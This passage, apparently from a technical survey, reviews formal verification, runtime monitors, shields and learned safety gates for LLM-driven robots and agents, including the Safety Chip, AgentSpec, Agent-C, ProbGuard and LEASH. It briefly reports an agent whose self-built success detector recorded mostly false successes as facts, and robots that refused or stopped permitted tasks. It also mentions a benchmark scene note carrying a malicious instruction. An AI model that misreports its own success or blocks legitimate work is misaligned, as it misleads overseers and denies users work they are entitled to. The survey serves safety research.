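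Five runs are also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for CEDAR's joint success rate is 47.8% to 100%, and for a method with no successes in five runs it is 0 to 52.2%. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive. It is also somewhat unclear how much human help CEDAR had. One author supplied eight counterexamples for the sleep rule. Chen and colleagues write that they used no human counterexamples in the comparisons with code-writing agents, but the sleep automaton in the combined controller has nine states, as many as the one learned with this help.

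Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only how the two learned automata are combined. The combined automaton accepts exactly the traces that both accept, but either one may fail to capture the original sentence. A learned rule can lack a whole clause without any test failing if the selected symbols omit one that the instruction depends on, or if the language model and the person correcting it misunderstand the instruction in the same way. Chen and colleagues add that their automata are "not certified safety specifications" and are insufficient for physical robots unless engineers separately validate the sensing and the specifications and add enforcement and fail-safe control.

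### VeBot: checking a program while the map is incomplete

A model checker needs a model of the robot's surroundings, but a robot in an unfamiliar house does not have one yet. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeBot, which checks a program in pieces as the robot's map grows.

The language model writes programs in a domain-specific language with commands such as "forward", "goto" and "grasp", as well as conditions and loops. Before the robot moves, a compiler checks the whole program for errors such as missing semicolons, undefined variables, and commands in the wrong order (for example, driving to a coordinate before starting the mapping software). The compiler returns every error it finds to the language model, with its line number and cause.

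VeBot then goes through the commands in order and compares each with the current map. "Forward" requires enough free space ahead, "grasp" requires an object within the arm's reach, and "goto" requires a destination the robot can reach. VeBot adds each command that passes to the list to be run, and returns any that would cause a collision to the language model with an explanation. If the destination is in an unmapped area, VeBot cannot check whether the command is safe, so it sends the robot to the nearest reachable point on the known map, updates the map and checks again. It also pauses at a condition such as "if there is a bottle" until the robot has looked.

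The robot therefore alternates between driving and waiting for checks, and it may have done half the job before VeBot detects that the rest is impossible. This matters little when the robot is fetching a bottle, but it would matter if the job were dangerous to leave unfinished.

VeBot succeeded in over 88% of 35 simulated household tasks with each of five language models, while three methods that generate Python stayed below 60%. On a real robot, it succeeded in 80 to 93% of 15 tasks, depending on the language model, and the other methods in at most 53%. Nie and colleagues count a task as successful if the program runs without program errors or runtime failures after at most five repairs, so a program that met these conditions but fetched the wrong bottle would count as a success.

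VeBot checks each command only for collisions and reach, so as published it would not enforce the forklift rule. The checks also rely on the map as it was when they ran. Nie and colleagues leave unexpected changes in the surroundings to future work, but such changes are common in a warehouse with forklifts.

### Checking a drone mission against every layout

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, checks a mission before take-off against every layout of unknown obstacles possible within stated limits. It uses an *SMT solver* ("satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions and can also prove that there are none.

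The team wrote the drone's policy themselves, but engineers could encode a language model's plan in the same way. The drone moves through a three-dimensional grid towards its destination. It climbs if an obstacle blocks the next cell and steps sideways if a no-fly zone does. The positions and sizes of the obstacles and zones are unknowns, each with a permitted range. The solver then has to answer this question:

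∃θ ∃r: Run<sub>K</sub>(r, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(r, θ)

The solver checks whether there is a layout θ within the ranges, and a run *r* of K steps in that layout, in which the drone breaks the requirement Φ. Φ requires the drone to avoid all obstacles and zones, stay within its altitude and battery limits, and land at the destination within K steps. If such a layout and run exist, the solver returns the layout and flight path as a counterexample. If none exist, the mission is correct for every layout within the ranges, up to K steps. Engineers call this *bounded* correctness.

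One mission used a grid 100 cells long in each direction, with up to two obstacles and one no-fly zone. The solver took 0.41 seconds to find a position for the zone that blocks the drone's usual path. For another range of layouts, with two obstacles, two zones and K = 30, it proved that no violation is possible. Ranges of this size contain millions of billions of layouts, too many to simulate.

This number makes the proof seem more impressive than it is. The drone's path in that case never goes beyond 28 on one axis of the grid, and every obstacle and zone starts at 38 or higher, so the path cannot meet any of them. Ul Ain and colleagues placed their "safe" ranges away from the drone's path and their "risky" ranges on or near it. On the three largest grids, all 10,766 reported queries for risky ranges found a violation. The experiments show that the solver can search a huge number of layouts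 in seconds, but they include no reported case in which it proved that the drone gets safely past an obstacle in its way.

The model also assumes that obstacles stay still, leaves out speed, and checks the drone's position only at grid points and not in between.

### Ranking the checks by what a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive over a model (GLM2FSA) | No behaviour of the model breaks the rules, however long it runs | Whether the model and the rules are right |
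| Exhaustive within bounds (the drone missions) | No violation within K steps for any layout in the stated ranges | Longer runs and other layouts, as well as the above |
| Sampled in simulation | No violation in the runs that engineers tried | All other runs, and whether the simulator is right |
| Judged by another language model | The judge found no fault | Whether there is one |

VeBot spans more than one row. Its compiler checks the whole program, but only for errors of form, order and type, while its collision check covers one stretch of the program on one map.

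The top row depends on who wrote the model. In GLM2FSA, the system's designer wrote it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which GPT-5 translated plans into formal models for a model checker. The system classified plans as conforming or not with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.3%, but nobody had verified that the formal models meant the same as the plans. Exhaustive checks also become impractical as plans grow. According to the review, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task can involve hundreds.

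If a robot fails in 1% of situations, the chance that it gets through 300 independently sampled simulated runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 clean runs, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, as long as the simulated situations are as varied as the real ones. A layout that occurs once in a million flights would almost certainly not come up in 300 runs, but the SMT solver would find it if it lay within the ranges.

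Success in simulation doesn't always carry over to real robots, either. Li and colleagues report that programs from ReSkill succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulated copies of real scenes, but in only 62 of 80 on the real robot. In a study of robotic endoscopy, recorded data seemed to support a controller that failed in all 16 physical attempts.

This last case also shows that a check's rank in the table does not measure how closely it reflects the real machine. Sixteen physical attempts revealed more about that controller than a proof based on an inaccurate model could have.

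### Why a language model's approval is not verification

Language models can be good at finding faults in plans. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a language model judge found up to 90% of the faults, with a precision of up to 100%. An engineer could reasonably question ranking such a judge below a simulation.

A verifier uses a defined procedure to check a defined property, so a pass rules out specific failures. A second language model judging the same plan or program doesn't have to consider any defined set of cases, so its approval can't rule out any failure. Kim and colleagues therefore class this kind of critique as lower-assurance. They also describe neural networks trained to imitate a formal checker, which are faster than the checker but only as reliable as their training data and measured error rates allow.

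The difference between a judge and a sound model checker grows when the planner can try again after a rejection, as it can in most of these systems. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of bad plans, independently each time, and that the planner produces five bad plans in a row for a difficult order. The chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A sound model checker would reject every bad plan, however many times the planner tried. In practice, the judge's errors aren't independent. If the planner and the judge are similar models, they may miss the same problems, and Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that produces unsafe plans can also justify them.

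Li and colleagues collect measurements of judges that assess what a robot did rather than its plan. On the FailBench benchmark, the best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. For 15.3% of robot runs, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict between success and failure when the researchers reworded the instruction. In a third study, an agent built its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector then reported 699 successes, 91% of which were wrong. The agent stored these verdicts as facts, and its final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two other runs with the same setup.

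A language model judge is more useful when it has better evidence. *PerceptTwin* (2026) reconstructs the robot's surroundings in simulation and runs the plan there. It uses fixed rules to detect any skill whose preconditions fail, and a language model to compare the scene before and after. This judge receives the user's request and the results of the planner's actions but not the planner's arguments, so persuasive arguments cannot affect its verdict. It can also flag outcomes that no rule covers, such as a robot parking in front of the fire exit after inspecting the pump. Such a flag is a good reason to stop the plan and perhaps to add a rule to the specification, but the lack of one does not prove that the plan is safe.

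## Monitors and shields that act while the system runs

A plan that passes every check can be out of date by the time the robot carries it out. The inspection robot may set off while the bay is empty and find a forklift there two minutes later. Engineers therefore add software that checks behaviour as it happens. Monitors only report violations or warn of them. A filter sits between the motors and whatever proposes actions, and can stop or change a proposed action. A shield is a filter that substitutes a permitted action, though researchers in formal methods usually reserve the word for filters that an algorithm synthesizes from a temporal-logic formula.

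These monitors and shields don't need access to the reasoning behind a proposal, so the proposal can come from a language model, a person with a joystick or a vision-language-action model that produces no plan.

### What shows up in a trace that has not ended

A check made while the system runs can use only the trace so far. That is enough to detect a broken "never" rule but not a broken "eventually" rule, as the first section explained. In run B, a monitor can report the forbidden entry at step 2, and a filter that receives the command to enter before the motors do can prevent it. But if the robot keeps putting off the pump inspection, a monitor can never conclude that the rule is broken.

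One way round this is to check for unmet requirements when the robot tries to finish. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that had to deliver a book to a bookshelf. One of its ten rules required it to visit the television at some point after putting the book down. The robot put the book on the shelf and signalled that it was done. The monitor flagged a problem only then, because stopping would have meant never making the visit. This works for tasks that end, but a robot that never tries to stop can put off the visit forever.

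The other way is to set a deadline, which turns an "eventually" rule into a "never" rule: the deadline must never pass without the required response. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) checks traffic laws of the form G(trigger → F<sub>[0,K]</sub> response). For example, a car that has a yellow light and a stop line ahead must stop within 100 control cycles (ten seconds). An automaton starts a countdown at the trigger, cancels it if the car stops, and moves to a "violated" state if time runs out. As published, the countdown allows one cycle more than the formula does.

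A monitor can report a missed deadline, but a filter is useful only if it acts well before the deadline. If a forklift is parked in the bay until the deadline has passed, no filter can keep the robot out of the bay and also make it inspect the pump in time.

### The Safety Chip

Yang, Raman and their team at Brown University built one of the early runtime checks for robots driven by language models. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates each one into LTL, and an expert verifies the formulas. The software joins the formulas into a single conjunction and converts it into an automaton. The robot's language model then proposes one action at a time. If an action would put the automaton in a state from which it can no longer accept, the software blocks it, explains the violation to the model in English and asks for another action.

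The team tested this with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules each. When GPT-4 had the rules only in its prompt, it obeyed them all in 56% of runs. With the Safety Chip and the formulas as translated, the figure was 84% in one set of experiments and 94% in the other. Both figures rose to 100% after experts had verified the formulas, so the remaining violations came from the translation and not from the check. With verified formulas, the robot still completed 98% of its tasks.

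The team also ran the system on a Spot robot with up to ten rules, and the system broke none of them. GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt obeyed them all in only 34% of runs, and never when there were more than five. A current model would probably keep track of ten rules much better than GPT-4 did. The system's 100% compliance also depends on assumptions that Yang and colleagues state: the verified formulas contain no errors, nothing fails mechanically, and the system has correct information about where everything is.

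The Safety Chip does not account for what others might do next. Under the presence ban, which forbids the robot to be in the bay at the same time as a forklift, it would let the robot drive into an empty bay, because the automaton still has many acceptable continuations. If a forklift then drove in, the robot would violate the ban, and blocking its next action would not help. A synthesized shield treats the forklift as an opponent, so without the interlock it would not let the robot in at all.

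### SafeTap: a synthesized shield for a walking robot

SafeTap synthesizes a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes spoken-style commands such as "Trot slowly and turn left." Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses the robot's actions, and the shield only corrects them. Rodríguez and Sánchez did not try to synthesize the whole controller, because uneven ground and foot contacts don't fit into a small finite model.

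The language model turns each command into 17 bits. Four of them record which feet are on the ground now and four which feet should be there next. Two select the gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop), four set a speed level from 0 to 15, and one each controls turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings: terrain, slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery level and any outside disturbance. The rules compare these fields:

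G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)

A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many situations, so the synthesis algorithm always reaches an answer. It runs before the robot starts and produces a finite-state machine. At every step, this machine takes its current state, the surroundings and the proposed action, and outputs the same action or a corrected one. For example, if the model proposes speed 5 on slippery ground, the machine lowers it to 3 or less. The machine needs memory because some rules depend on the past, such as a rule that the robot must stop after slipping for several steps.

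The team simulated four types of robot in 120 scenarios each. A scenario lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. These are the total numbers of violations:

| Source of the commands | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model acting as planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, given generated explanations of earlier corrections | 356 | 0 |

The zeros are expected, because the team counted violations of the same rules that the shield enforces, in a simulator that supplies the same 20 bits that the shield reads. The result confirms that the synthesis and the code work as intended, but this test could not show that speed 3 is slow enough for ice. Measuring whether the robot keeps its balance would be a better test. In a separate experiment with odd commands, the team counted an average of 26 "instability events" per type of robot without the shield,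 but the paper gives no figure for the same robots with the shield.

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) reports predicted violations separately from contacts with obstacles. Its filter for a four-legged robot simulates the next few footsteps and looks for other footholds if it predicts a collision. At moderate settings, 8 to 10 planning steps still contained a predicted violation, and the simulated robot touched an obstacle in about 30 time steps. Most contacts happened while a leg was swinging between safe footholds. Doubling the filter's search effort increased contact to 46 to 51 time steps, because the robot had moved on by the time the new plan was ready.

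SafeTap's shield avoids this problem because its lookup took only about 0.1 milliseconds of the 20 available at each step. The paper also reports under 4 milliseconds for the language model, which is hard to believe for a cloud model unless most steps reused an earlier answer. The command translator for Autoware, described earlier, took a median of 1.67 seconds. A shield would make such a delay matter less, because it checks even an old command against current readings.

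The results for the odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", also suggest a drawback of the shield, because the average speed level fell by about a third, from 10.95 without it to 7.08 with it. Some of that slowdown is intended, since a robot on slippery ground should slow down.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and an enforcement

Synthesis requires a formal model of everything the rules mention. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer something closer to ordinary programming. AgentSpec is a domain-specific language in which each rule has three working parts. Here is a rule for Apollo, an open-source driving system:

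- *Trigger*: the state of the car or its surroundings changes.
- *Condition*: the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away.
- *Enforcement*: Apollo's planner has to keep 10 metres behind other vehicles, 15 when giving way and 20 when overtaking, and stop 10 metres short of obstacles.

The rule changes the planner's settings and leaves the driving to Apollo. Other rules can stop the system, run a prepared action, ask a person for permission or have the language model reconsider. Stopping the system is a much stronger safeguard than having the model reconsider, because a stop takes effect whatever the model outputs, while a model that reconsiders may repeat its mistake.

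For software agents, the team wrote 25 rules and gave an agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 programs, in two categories, did not contain the flaw the agent had been asked to write. The rules flagged 91% of the programs outside those categories. Human reviewers made the final decision on each flagged program and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless.

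In simulated household tasks, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category without AgentSpec, and none in any of the ten categories with it. In driving, the car obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios. The team wrote or adopted the rules with these hazards and laws in mind, so the results show that the language can express such rules, but not how well someone would do if they had to anticipate the hazards.

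OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote rules from a few examples. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs and about 71% of the hazardous household actions, and they prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule was meant to enforce a 30 km/h limit in fog or rain but applied it only in the fast lane.

An AgentSpec condition can look at earlier actions, but the programmer has to write the code for this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose language has built-in ways to specify the sequence of actions. For example, a developer can require that a customer-service agent confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order, and that the order belong to that customer.

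Agent-C checks each tool call (a request to another program) before it runs. As the language model writes the call, an SMT solver, like the one that checked the drone missions, determines whether adding the call to the history would break the rules. If it would, the software goes back to the last acceptable point in the text and makes the model write something else. Companies that host models usually don't reveal the probabilities needed for this, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and asks for another. If it finds no acceptable call within a set number of attempts, it issues a harmless one that only records an error.

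In tests with retail and airline customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and 100% with it. With Agent-C, it also completed slightly more tasks within the rules (75.2% instead of 71.8%). Open-weight models complied in 38% of cases on average without any safeguard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. As with SafeTap, the 100% covers only the rules the system enforces. Rules about what must happen after an action are again harder to enforce. If the model ends the conversation before doing what such a rule requires, Agent-C can only mark the session as having ended in error.

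A similar rule for the warehouse could require the robot to look for forklifts before it enters the bay. But a forklift can arrive after the robot looks and before it enters, whereas the owner of an order in a database is unlikely to change between the check and the call.

### Predicting a violation

A rule against collisions can do little if it is triggered only when a car is about to hit another, so ProbGuard estimates how likely the system is to stay safe from its current state. From recorded runs, it learns a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each transition, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In one example, a household robot in the kitchen with the stove off had turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, so the chain gives that transition a probability of 16.85%. A program then calculates the probability of never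 reaching an unsafe state, such as leaving the stove unattended for too long. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard warns the agent or halts it.

The team tested it on seven driving scenarios in Apollo that ended in a violation. In one, the warning came on average 12.6 seconds before a collision with a threshold of 0.3, and 38.7 seconds before with a stricter threshold of 0.7. In another, a car failed to stop at a red light. The warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation at 0.3, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 14 centimetres, and 15 seconds before at 0.7.

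Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also give a formula for the number of recordings needed to keep the estimated probabilities within a stated error. The driving models used 30 recordings per scenario, far fewer than the formula requires, so the warnings have experimental support but no formal guarantee. A chain learned from past behaviour also becomes unreliable if the agent or its surroundings change, so a warehouse that doubled its forklift traffic would need new recordings.

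### Barrier functions for continuous motion

The methods so far deal with separate steps and actions. A *control barrier function* limits motion directly, by restricting how fast a robot may approach the edge of the safe region. Suppose the robot's state *x* (its position, for instance) changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where *u* is the command. Engineers choose a function *h* that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The filter then allows only commands for which

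∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. Far from the edge, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, *h* is zero and may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality therefore stays safe. If the language model or planner asks for a command that breaks the inequality, the filter calculates the nearest one that satisfies it. This is usually a small optimization problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

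For the warehouse, let *d* be the robot's distance from the threshold of the bay in metres, and suppose that it must stop at least half a metre short while a forklift is inside. Then h = d − 0.5. If the robot drives straight at the threshold at speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*, and the inequality becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may move at up to 2 m/s at a distance of 2.5 metres and up to 0.5 m/s at 1 metre, and it must stand still at 0.5 metres.

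This calculation assumes that the robot can change its speed at once. On a wet floor where it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so it would slide into the bay. The engineers would have to include the braking distance:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a)

where *a* is the braking the robot can always achieve. The limit also has to apply on every approach, because a forklift may enter when the robot is already close.

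A wheeled robot on a flat floor is an easy case for barrier functions. Shirwatkar and colleagues note that valid barrier functions are very difficult to construct for legged robots, which repeatedly make and break contact with the ground, and that contacts missing from the model can void the guarantee. When they tested a barrier filter that modeled their four-legged robot as a unicycle, the robot touched obstacles more often than it did with their own method, which has no formal guarantee.

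### LEASH: gates that are learned models

A barrier function can steer an arm along a path free of collisions while the arm lowers a phone into a bowl of water. Somebody would first have to write a rule about phones and water, then others about hair dryers and coffee. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, use learned models that judge the scene instead. Their system has 13 safety rules in ordinary English, such as one to keep electrical devices out of liquids, and three gates:

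- The *task gate* reviews the user's instruction together with the current camera images.
- The *action gate* reviews each action that the planner proposes.
- The *commit gate* reviews certain steps that may be impossible to undo, at present only opening the gripper and pouring.

At each gate, a "decision model", which outputs a score instead of text in response to a fixed question, rates the proposal's safety from 0 to 1. A proposal goes ahead only if its score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 for the first two gates and 0.3 for the third.

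The team also built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical robot arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves. In other tasks, the obvious route is dangerous, a hand or a cat appears halfway through, a note in the scene contains a malicious instruction, or the robot has to remember an allergy. "Harm" includes situations that would probably cause damage, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. On the physical arm, each planner did each task once:

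| Planner | Harm in simulation, without → with LEASH | Harm on the physical arm, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 of 13 → 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 of 13 → 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 of 13 → 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 of 13 → 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 of 13 → 5 of 13 |

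These are large reductions, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose for every planner. But the experiment does not show how much the gates contributed, because the planners with LEASH also received the 13 rules and those without it did not. The rules seem to have mattered a great deal. In the simulation logs, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which now had the rules, refused the others themselves. A baseline with the rules but no gates would show how much the gates add. There were also few physical runs. A planner that caused harm in 20% of such tasks would still cause none in 13 runs about one time in 18.

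The gates can let unsafe actions through, whereas a formal shield cannot if its model is accurate. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate, depending on the decision model. A gate call takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, so the system cannot check continuously during a movement. This may be why LEASH did not help Gemini 4 Argon with sudden events such as a hand reaching into the target basket. The harm rate for those tasks was 17.8% without LEASH and 20.0% with it.

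Formal and learned checks can work together because they miss different things. A shield suits the forklift ban, which is easy to write down and must be checked within milliseconds. Nobody can list every object that should not go into a microwave, so a learned gate that is right most of the time is better there than no rule.

### Over-blocking

A harm rate means little without the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes, because a robot that never moves causes almost no harm. The Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, came close to never moving in 39 simulated runs of RoboRisk tasks. It caused no harm and had a safe success rate of 28%, but all of those successes were refusals or stops.

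The loss of completed tasks varies a good deal between systems. AgentSpec's handwritten rules reduced the completion of safe household tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule written by o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. When ProbGuard warned the household agent and let it replan, unsafe behaviour fell by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. When ProbGuard halted the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was warned.

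Wrong formulas can also block actions that should be allowed. In one set of experiments, the Safety Chip's success rate was 76% when the translated formulas were unverified and 98% after experts had verified them.

Under the odd commands, SafeTap's shield intervened at an average rate of 7%. If this means 7% of steps, the shield changed about 11,000 actions, but the unshielded robots committed only 123 violations in the same number of steps. The team may have counted a long violation only once, or the shield may have had to act well before each violation. Otherwise, most of its corrections were unnecessary.

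Sometimes the language model itself refuses a risky task. When the task was to move a blade past a person's hand, GPT-6 Astra did so safely in 16 of 18 simulated runs. On the physical robot arm, with a mannequin as the person, it declined without moving, as did GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When the team replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once. The refusals occurred without LEASH, and adding LEASH did not lead to a single completed run. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules caused them. Such caution prevents injuries, but a robot that stops work whenever someone is near is of little use in a warehouse.

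### When no safe action is left

A synthesized shield always leaves at least one permitted action, as long as the environment behaves as it does in the model. If the rules cannot all be satisfied in that model, no shield can be synthesized. In SafeTap's model, the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulator kept to the same limit. A real robot that stepped off a loading platform could encounter a larger change, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

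Most of the other systems stop. Yang and colleagues ran three tests in which the rules contradicted the task, and the Safety Chip aborted each time without breaking a rule. Two agents without it tried to complete the task anyway and broke the rules. Stopping is a reasonable default for a customer-service agent too, since an order that nobody opens doesn't change.

For a machine in motion, stopping can be dangerous or illegal. In one of the driving scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, a car breaks the law by stopping in the fast lane behind an obstacle. A legged robot cannot freeze with two feet in the air. When LEASH's commit gate blocks an arm from releasing a hot pan, the arm keeps holding it until the planner finds another place for it.

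The inspection robot would be in this position if the interlock failed and a forklift drove in beside it. Once the robot has broken the presence ban, the formula remains violated whether the robot drives out, presses against the wall or stands still. Engineers therefore have to write a separate fallback rule, and they need to ask the forklift drivers whether they would rather the robot stayed still or tried to get out of their way.

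## Whether the symbols match the physical world

Synthesis, model checking, monitors and shields all work with propositions such as *forklift*. Separate software has to decide from camera images or other readings whether a forklift is in the bay, and any error it makes passes through every later check.

### The labelling function

The rule that decides which propositions are true is called the *labelling function*. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the standard definition. If S is the set of states a system can be in and AP is its set of atomic propositions, the labelling function is

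L: S → 2<sup>AP</sup>

which assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it. Their example is a robot in an office building that must stay out of the conference room while people are using it, a rule with the same form as the presence ban. If the robot is in the storage room during a meeting, L returns "storage room" and "conference room busy".

In this definition the labels are correct because L reads the true state. A real robot has only an image and a detector that estimates the label from it. Here is the first section's example of a forklift behind a stack of pallets, step by step:

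| Step | What happened | What the software recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | dock |
| 1 | forklift | (none) |
| 2 | forklift, bay | bay |
| 3 | forklift, bay, pump | bay, pump |
| 4 | forklift | (none) |
| 5 | dock | dock |

The middle column is run B, which breaks the entry ban at step 2, while the right-hand column satisfies the ban. A synthesized controller provably satisfies its formula for every sequence of labels that the model allows, and it has done so here. A monitor reading the same labels detects no violation, and a shield does not intervene.

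### What a 1% miss rate adds up to

Call it an encounter when the robot arrives at the threshold while a forklift is in the bay. If the detector misses 1% of forklifts, independently each time, the chance of at least one miss in 200 encounters is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The expected number of misses in 200 encounters is two. After each miss, the robot may drive in beside a forklift even though the controller still satisfies its formula. To reduce the chance of even one miss to 5%, the engineers would need a detector that misses only about one forklift in 3,900.

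Misses in consecutive camera frames may not be independent, because a forklift behind pallets can stay behind them for many frames. A detector that missed 1% of frames independently would almost never miss ten in a row. Missed encounters can also cluster, for instance on dark winter evenings. The expected number is still two, but the robot may go for months without a miss and then have several in a week.

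Perception can also fail at the same time as another component. Water on the warehouse floor, for example, could confuse the camera with reflections and also make the wheels slip. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends using an average error rate for the perception component only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, the analysis has to consider individual cases.

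False alarms cause a different problem. If the detector always mistakes a yellow rack for a forklift, the robot waits at the threshold forever. The controller was synthesized on the assumption that the bay is free of forklifts infinitely often, and although this holds for the bay itself, it doesn't hold for the detector's labels.

Engineers can include both kinds of error in the analysis. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector reports each class, given the class actually present. It combines this table with the controller in a Markov chain and computes the probability that the whole system satisfies an LTL formula. The result is a probability rather than a yes or no, and it is only as accurate as the error rates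 in the table.

### Intent, action and world

Quartey distinguishes three ways a robot's symbols can fail to match reality. The robot may misunderstand the user's *intent*, as when the inspection robot drives to the wrong pump. An *action* may not have its intended effect, as when the robot takes a blurred picture of the right pump. And the robot's internal model of the *world* may no longer match its surroundings, as when it looks for the pump where it stood last week. Quartey's dissertation presents a system for each problem: LIMP for intent, PACTS for action and REALM for the world.

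### LIMP: finding the objects an instruction mentions

*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) introduced LIMP for robots that have a three-dimensional map of a building but no list of the objects inside. The robot first drives around with a camera that also measures depth. When an instruction arrives, GPT-4 translates it into an LTL formula whose propositions contain descriptions of objects, such as "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove".

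A detection model then searches the stored pictures for every cabinet, fridge and stove. A second model marks which pixels belong to each, and the software uses the depth readings to place those pixels on the map. It then uses eight comparisons, such as "above", "next to" and "left of", to test the relations between objects, and discards every cabinet that does not fit. The planner builds its route from the formula and the remaining objects, and treats the area around anything the user wants to avoid as an obstacle.

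"Left of" and "in front of" depend on the viewpoint, and LIMP evaluates them from the origin of the map's coordinates. A worker who faces the other way and asks for the pump to the left of the door could therefore get the wrong pump, even if the formula and the plan are correct.

The software lists, in English, the objects it extracted from the instruction and the sequence of subgoals, and the user can correct either in a dialogue. It also shows where on the map it found each object. The map is more useful for checking perception, since wrong detections are the main source of error in finding objects, but the user can't correct a detection there. Someone will notice if the detector misses a pump the robot was sent to, because the robot will have nowhere to go. A missed object that the robot should avoid is harder to notice, because the map has no region to avoid, and the planner may send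 the robot straight through.

The team tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. It compared LIMP with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model lists the subgoals, and Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program. A plan counted as successful if it met every requirement in the instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
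| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Indirect or conversational wording | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple "move this there" | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order of events | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Complex order and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

These results involved no human correction. LIMP did much better on instructions where order and avoidance mattered. It did worse than NLMap-SayCan on instructions that leave the choice of object open, such as a request for some fruit the speaker would like. All three systems used the same version of GPT-4, which is now old, and a current model would probably raise all the scores.

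The comparison provides little evidence of how well LIMP finds objects, because the team gave the two other systems LIMP's object-finding software. For the last group of instructions, LIMP ordered the subgoals correctly in 92% of cases but produced a successful plan in only 79%. At least five of the 39 plans therefore failed for a reason other than order, such as a wrong object or a missed avoidance rule. The published figures don't separate these causes.

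### When an action does not do what its model says

A planner assumes that each action has the effect described in its model, but Quartey points out that a command to close the gripper is not enough evidence that the robot is holding the book. The inspection robot has the same problem if its software sets *pump* to true as soon as the inspection script finishes. If there were steam on the lens, the trace would still satisfy F(pump ∧ F dock), even though nobody had a usable picture. The engineers could instead have the software set *pump* to true only after checking that the gauge is legible in the picture.

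An action model can also lack a precondition. For example, the proposition "at the pump" may be true on both sides of the pump when the gauge is visible from only one. Quartey suggests treating repeated failures as a sign that the model is missing a condition, or that one proposition covers situations that call for different behaviour.

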